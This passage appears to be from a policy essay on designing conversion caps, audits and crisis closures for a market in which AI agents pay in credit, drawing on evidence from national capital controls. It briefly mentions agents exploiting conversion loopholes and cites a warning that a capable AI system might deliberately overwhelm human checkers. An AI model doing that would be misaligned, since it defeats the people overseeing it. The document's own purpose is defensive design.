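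A crisis can also spread without any money crossing the border. If agents ordered supplies for hundreds of hospitals and a shared error led them all to cancel on the same morning, a limit on conversion would not protect the hospitals. Davidovic and Tourpe worry that agents built on similar models will act alike, for instance by sending payments at the same moment and straining the system that settles them. A conversion limit could add to the danger, because holders who expect the gateway to close will rush to convert first, and agents can do so faster than any human depositor.

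### Findings that need only a gain and a hiding place

The findings on evasion apply where people can gain by moving money across a border and can disguise the transfer as permitted trade. Agent credit would meet both conditions once it was worth more on one side of the gateway than on the other and sellers could convert their earnings. Most findings about how controls succeed, or how to measure them, depend on further conditions.

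| Finding on capital controls | What it depends on | Whether it applies to agent credit |
|---|---|---|
| Fake trade grows with the price gap | A gain and a permitted trade | Yes, probably at lower cost to the evader |
| A fixed deposit weighs most on short stays | A gateway that can hold the deposit | Yes |
| People evade quotas with borrowed allowances | Limits on each person | Only if the limit follows the owner, not the wallet |
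| Banks check customers to protect their licences | An authority that grants and withdraws licences | Only if a government takes part |
| Controls let a country set its own interest rate | A central bank with its own currency | Not unless somebody sets an interest rate on credit |
| Trade records disagree when one side lies | Two separate records | No, but inspectors can trace the money instead |
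| Savers who move into dollars stay there for years | Habit | Doubtful |

The last row also matters for enforcement. Many people obey capital controls because evasion is a nuisance or because they do not know a dealer. An agent that searches for the best return on its owner's behalf has no such inertia. Davidovic and Tourpe cite a forecast that agents will keep moving deposits to whichever account pays most, which would end the profit that banks make from customers who leave their money where it is. The same agents could find a gap in a conversion rule within minutes and use it for every owner at once.

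Developers can train an agent to refuse to fake an invoice, an option no finance ministry had with its steel importers. This would deter casual evaders, but determined ones could switch to an open-source model without that training or write the few lines of code needed to fake a sale.

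## A worked design for the border of an agent economy

Any border around an agent economy will leak, so its designers have to decide how much leakage they can accept. The hypothetical market below works through that decision. Some of its rules copy measures that governments have tried, with documented results. The other rules rest on reasoning alone, and nobody has tested any of them on a real agent market.

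In this market, agents pay one another in a credit that the operator sells for $1. Each month, human firms buy $100 million of services from agents, including searches, translations and market reports. They pay with $70 million of credit bought from the operator and $30 million that they earned by selling computing and data to agents. The agents' owners buy another $30 million of credit to fund the agents' spending on computing and data. Owners then cash out the $100 million of service income, so in an ordinary month as many dollars come in as go out.

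The operator also gave every new user a starting grant of credit, an idea that Tomašev and colleagues considered. Users now hold 600 million credits, and the operator has only $240 million in reserve. If everyone tried to cash out at once, most would get nothing. The operator therefore caps cash-outs of unused grants, trading profits and savings at a total of $20 million a month. Payments for services do not count toward the cap. If holders reach the cap every month, the reserve lasts a year.

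The cap is meant to stop a crash among agents from emptying the reserve and leaving human suppliers unpaid. It is too loose to also keep the grants equal. An operator that gave no grants and held a dollar in reserve for every credit would not need the cap, so a designer should first ask whether the grants justify having a border.

### Cap, fee or deposit

Suppose that in a bad month the holders of 60 million credits want to leave because they expect the credit to lose a quarter of its value. A 2 per cent fee would stop almost none of them, since they would pay 2 cents per credit to avoid losing 25. A waiting deposit, where the operator pays 70 per cent at once and keeps the rest for a month without interest, would cost them 0.15 per cent of the sum at an interest rate of 6 per cent a year. It would let out $42 million immediately and $18 million a month later. Only the cap would keep the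 outflow to $20 million.

Chile required a deposit on money coming in, which weighed most on short-term investments. *Controls on Capital Inflows* (De Gregorio, Edwards and Valdés, 2000) describes two details that a designer could use. Borrowers short of cash could instead pay a fee slightly higher than the interest they would have lost on the deposit. For a time, investors could also make the deposit in yen, which cost them less because yen interest rates were lower, but the central bank required dollars from January 1995.

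A deposit on purchases of credit would discourage traders who want to enter the agent market for an hour. In this market the cap would already limit their exit, so the deposit would add little. It would suit an operator with full reserves who worried about short-term inflows but not about a run.

A cap on outflows needs a rule for dividing it among holders. If the operator served requests in order of arrival, the owners of the fastest agents would take the whole cap. The operator instead collects requests for a day and fills the same fraction of each. The daily share of the cap is about $670,000, so if requests total $2 million, everyone gets a third of what they asked for. Holders might then ask for three times what they want, so the operator locks the unfilled part of each request for a week. These rules come from reasoning and have no precedent in capital controls.

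The operator also charges 1.5 per cent on cash-outs under the cap, which raises up to $300,000 a month to pay for audits. The charge would not hold back a run. The IMF objects when a member's official measure creates a second exchange rate more than 2 per cent above or below the market rate, and the charge stays within that margin.

### Who checks the conversions

Several payment firms act as gateways, each with a licence from the operator. For every conversion of service income, the gateway asks for four things:

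- the verified identity of the person or firm that owns the selling agent
- a bill that names the service, the quantity and the price
- a confirmation that the buyer sends separately, from its own accounts
- the source of the credits that the buyer used

The ledger supplies most of the last item. Customs officials had a second record to compare, which a shared ledger lacks, so the buyer's confirmation provides one. Tomašev and colleagues would likewise tie each agent to a verified legal owner, including agents created by other agents, and would make agents deposit a stake before taking on high-risk tasks. In this market the gateways also deposit a stake, and lose part of it for each false bill they pass. This gives them a reason to check bills, much as banks have a reason to check customers if they can lose their currency licences.

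The operator gives each owner an allowance of $2,000 a month without paperwork, however many bills and agents that owner has. Exempting small bills instead could encourage owners to split large ones, as importers did in the Philippines. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) examines a programme there in which private inspectors checked goods from certain countries before shipment. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers split their consignments to stay below the limit. Splitting declined after the government cut the limit to $2,500 and then to $500 in 1990. Importers then moved goods through duty-free export zones, and Yang could not rule out that total evasion had stayed the same.

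With several gateways, cheats in the agent market would look for the laxest one, so all gateways use the same price list and share their records of refused bills. In a similar case, the EU's anti-fraud office asked member countries to watch for Chinese textiles and shoes with falsely low prices, and Britain did not follow its advice. According to the office, fraudsters moved their business to Britain from other member countries, as the CJEU's *The United Kingdom has failed to fulfil its obligations* (2022) reports. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled against Britain.

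Human staff handle only the bills that a program flags. If the market's $100 million of services comes in 100,000 bills a month, staff would otherwise have to handle more than 3,000 a day, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable system might deliberately overwhelm human checkers.

### How much gets out

A holder with 10,000 unused credits can get around the cap with help from a firm and a seller. Suppose the firm owes the seller 100,000 credits for real work. The holder sends the firm the 10,000 credits, the seller bills the firm for 110,000, and the firm pays in full. Because the bill matches the payment, the gateway gives the seller $110,000. The seller keeps a commission and passes the rest of the extra $10,000 to the holder.

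If sellers overstate all service bills by 10 per cent, $10 million a month escapes on top of the $20 million the cap allows, and the $240 million reserve lasts eight months instead of twelve. If service trade grows tenfold with the same overstatement, $100 million a month escapes, five times the cap, and the reserve lasts two months.

Write *T* for the true value of services, *o* for the overstatement and *K* for the cap. The leak is *o* · *T*, and it equals the cap when

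*o* = *K*/*T*.

That happens at an overstatement of 20 per cent now, but at only 2 per cent after the growth. So a cap that holds in a small market can fail as the market grows, even if nobody becomes less honest.

The 10 per cent is an assumption, but it is below the share of mainland China's trade with Hong Kong that Liu and colleagues judged fake in December 2015.

### Four ways to shrink the leak

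Suppose the $300,000 that the fee raises pays for auditors to check a sample of 2 per cent of bills, at $150 each. If the credit sells unofficially for 90 cents and a false bill costs 2 cents per credit to arrange, a cheat gains 8 cents on each credit. Under the evader's condition, which weighs that gain against the chance of a fine, a 2 per cent chance of an audit deters the cheat only if the fine is more than four times the overstated sum. Auditors should also check large bills more often, or cheats will hide their excess in a few of them.

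To make sure it can collect fines, the operator requires a stake from sellers. A seller who bills $100,000 of services a month and overstates them by 10 per cent would owe $40,000. An honest seller of the same size also has to lock up $40,000, which at 6 per cent interest costs $200 a month, or 0.2 per cent of sales. If auditors recognise only half the false bills they see, both the fine and the stake have to double.

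**Reference prices.** Suppose $60 million of the services are common ones, such as searches, with many sales and a known price. EU customs officials spot undervalued imports using a reference price set at half the EU's average import price, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). A margin that wide catches only gross fraud and would miss a 10 per cent overstatement. The gateways therefore flag any common service billed at more than 5 per cent above its recent price. This limits the leak from common services to $3 million. The other $40 million of services still leaks $4 million, so the total is $7 million.

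Yang's study suggests that cheats would move their false billing to services without a reference price. If they moved all of it, they would have to overstate their bills for those services by 25 per cent, and the full $10 million would still escape.

Honest sellers with unusually high prices also need a way to defend them. In January 2026, the CJEU (2026) let Greek customs value textiles using the EU's statistical prices, but only as a last resort and only if the importer could justify a lower price. Officials must also give their reasons and use prices from about the same time, normally within 90 days. The gateways follow the first two of these rules, but they use prices from the past week because the price of computing can change a lot in 90 days.

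**A shorter list of services.** The operator could exempt only income from common services from the cap. With the 5 per cent limit on prices, the leak would be at most $3 million. But $40 million of honest work, including every one-off report, would compete for $20 million of cash-outs, so at least $20 million a month would have to wait. After tenfold growth, at least $380 million would have to wait. Sellers would also relabel a $5,000 report as thousands of searches at the standard price, much as importers in Madagascar seem to have relabelled taxed goods as fertiliser.

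**A rule on where credits come from.** Value can leak out even through genuine bills. If the credit sells unofficially for 90 cents, a firm can buy 100,000 credits from trapped holders for $90,000 and use them to pay a genuine bill. The seller collects $100,000 from the gateway, but the reserve never receives the $100,000 the firm would otherwise have paid in. This could happen with the whole $100 million of trade.

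Iceland's foreign customers did the same with cheap kronur. *IMF Advice on Crisis-Driven Capital Controls in Europe* (Honohan 2020) lists a ban on invoicing in kronur among the measures that closed such loopholes. The equivalent rule here is that firms must pay for services with credits they bought from the operator or earned from agents. An overstated bill then doesn't harm the reserve, because the buyer must first bring in the extra dollars.

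Cheats would turn to agents' purchases from firms. An agent could overpay a friendly firm for data, and the firm could spend the extra credits on services it would otherwise have bought with dollars, then pass those dollars to the agent's owner. But agents buy only $30 million a month from firms, so overstating those purchases by 10 per cent would leak $3 million a month.

The table compares these measures, assuming that audits halve any overstatement. That assumption is a guess.

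| Measure | Leak now, a month | Leak after tenfold growth | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $10m | $100m | None |
| Audits | $5m | $50m | Stakes, at about 0.2% of sales |
| Reference prices, if cheats stay put | $7m | $70m | Delays for high but genuine prices |
| Reference prices, if cheats move | $10m | $100m | The same delays |
| Common services only, with price limits | Up to $3m | Up to $30m | At least $20m of work waits each month; $380m after growth |
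| Rule on the source of credits | $3m | $30m | Firms must prove what they earned |
| Source rule and audits | $1.5m | $15m | Stakes and proof of earnings |

Only the last combination keeps the leak below the cap after tenfold growth, so the operator adopts it and uses reference prices to help the auditors choose which bills to check. After that growth, audits at the same rate would cost $3 million a month, far more than the fee could raise, so the operator would need to charge about 0.3 per cent on service bills.

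Honohan describes residents of Iceland who bought expensive items abroad and then reversed the purchase, which left their money outside the country. A seller in the agent economy could similarly convert income from a service into dollars and then cancel the sale, so the gateway takes back the dollars whenever a buyer gets a refund.

### Gauges and thresholds

The operator watches three gauges. The theory behind them comes from work on measuring capital controls, but the thresholds are judgements based on calculations for this market.

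| Gauge | Threshold | What the operator does | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unofficial price of the credit | More than 10% below $1 for three days | Raises audits from 2% to 5% of bills | Price gaps drove fake trade in China; the threshold is reasoning |
| Sellers' bills against buyers' records | A gap of $5m a month, a quarter of the cap | Audits the owners with the largest gaps and the gateways that approved them | Mirror statistics; the threshold is reasoning |
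| Services without a reference price | Their share of trade, now 40%, rises by 5 points in a month | Holds payment for new sellers of these services for a week and audits a tenth of their bills | Evaders in China and the Philippines moved to what officials checked least; the threshold is reasoning |

The 10 per cent threshold is the discount at which the fine of four times the sum stops deterring evasion at the usual audit rate. If the operator audits 5 per cent of bills, the same fine deters evasion at discounts of up to 22 per cent, but beyond that the operator cannot rely on fines. The price that triggers the alarm has to come from trades between unconnected owners, or somebody could set it off by selling credits cheaply to themselves.

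The second threshold is a fixed sum of money because a percentage would become too lax as trade grew. A gap of $5 million is 5 per cent of bills now but would be only 0.5 per cent after tenfold growth. Like mirror statistics, the second gauge catches only sellers who cheat without the buyer's help. The third gauge gives false alarms whenever a popular new service launches, so it triggers a delay rather than a ban.

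All three responses increase the checking, and none closes the exit. This choice rests on evidence from American money market funds, which hold short-term debt and let investors withdraw at any time. From 2016 these funds could charge fees or temporarily stop withdrawals in times of stress. In *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) found that these powers worsened the run on the funds in the Covid crisis. The US markets regulator (SEC, 2023) later abolished the power to stop withdrawals and the rule that allowed fees once a fund's liquid assets fell below a set level. If this operator announced that it would close the gateway when the reserve fell to $100 million, agents would start leaving well before then.

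### A sudden closure

Suppose a faulty update makes thousands of agents sell credit overnight, and by morning holders have asked to cash out $300 million. The daily share of the cap limits what they can get, but some will try to get more out with false service bills. The operator stops cash-outs under the cap and limits how fast agents can trade with one another. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated measures like these, from higher charges for the fastest agents to a pause of all but essential activity. Normal trading resumes once people have identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

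Payments for services continue, because human firms depend on them. The limits are modeled on those of Cyprus, which in March 2013 let each person withdraw €300 a day from each bank and allowed businesses €5,000 a day per account, with official approval required for larger transfers. The operator pays each seller up to $5,000 a day automatically, and staff check larger bills within a day. Each verified person may also cash out $100 once. With 200,000 users, that costs at most $20 million, the same as an ordinary month's cap. All other withdrawals wait, and the operator's own staff and sister companies cash out last.

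Large bills get extra checks because people who leave early can shift losses onto others. Large depositors who took their money out of Cypriot banks in 2012 got all of it. Honohan notes that some of those who stayed stood to lose more than 90 per cent. A week of unusual bills before a closure is the most likely sign of early withdrawals, so the auditors start with that week.

### Reopening the border

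Suppose unpaid bills for genuine services total $25 million. After paying those and the small withdrawals, the operator has $195 million left to back 555 million credits, or about 35 cents each. An auction can reduce the number of people waiting. If holders sell the operator 200 million credits at an average of 25 cents, the operator spends $50 million, and the reserve for each remaining credit rises to 41 cents. If the average price were above 35 cents, the remaining holders would be worse off.

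The World Economic Forum's *Why Iceland can now remove capital controls* (2015) lists the ways out that Iceland planned to offer, all at a discount: an auction, long-term government bonds in kronur, a bond in euros, and a locked account that paid no interest. The operator could offer a similar choice between the auction and a locked account that pays out over a year, while everyone stays free to spend credit on agents' services. Iceland later gave better terms to investors who had refused its auction, so the operator should commit in advance not to do the same, though holders may not believe the commitment.

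The operator frees short-term money last, which is the usual advice and what the Central Bank of Iceland planned to do. Ukraine's plan began with trade payments and direct investment and ended with individuals. Officials ordered the steps so that lifting one control would not weaken those still in force. In this design, the operator first removes the limits on service payments, then reopens the cap to owners who have held credit for more than a year, and then to everyone else. The operator should take each step only after the unofficial price has stayed within 10 per cent of the official one for 30 days. The IMF waits twelve months before it treats a gap between exchange rates as gone.

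Closures tend to last longer than planned. Iceland told the IMF in 2008 that it would lift its controls within two years, but according to the central bank's timeline, the last ones ended in summer 2021. Honohan concludes from interviews with officials in Iceland, Cyprus and Ukraine that the controls were more an instinctive reaction than a strategy with a clear end. The operator's closure therefore expires after 14 days unless a board of outsiders renews it and publishes its reasons. The expiry date cannot ensure a safe reopening, but it prevents the operator from extending the closure on its own.

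### A checklist for other designs

| Question | Warning sign | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What harm does the border prevent, and would full reserves prevent it more cheaply? | Several purposes, or none | Reasoning |
| How large is permitted trade compared with the cap? | A small overstatement would exceed the cap | Evidence that false trade follows price gaps; the arithmetic is reasoning |
| Do limits follow the owner? | Limits per wallet, or exemptions for small bills | Evidence from China and the Philippines |
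| Where do the credits that pay for services come from? | Buyers can use credit from any source | Evidence from Iceland |
| Who loses money if a gateway passes a false bill? | Nobody | Evidence from banks with currency licences |
| Which services have no reference price, and are they growing fastest? | Nobody keeps count | Evidence from China and the Philippines |
| Do alarms lead to more checks or to a closed exit? | A published level at which the exit closes | Evidence from money market funds, not capital controls |
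| Who can leave during a closure, and who decides when it ends? | The operator decides both | Evidence from Iceland and Cyprus on who loses; the outside board is reasoning |
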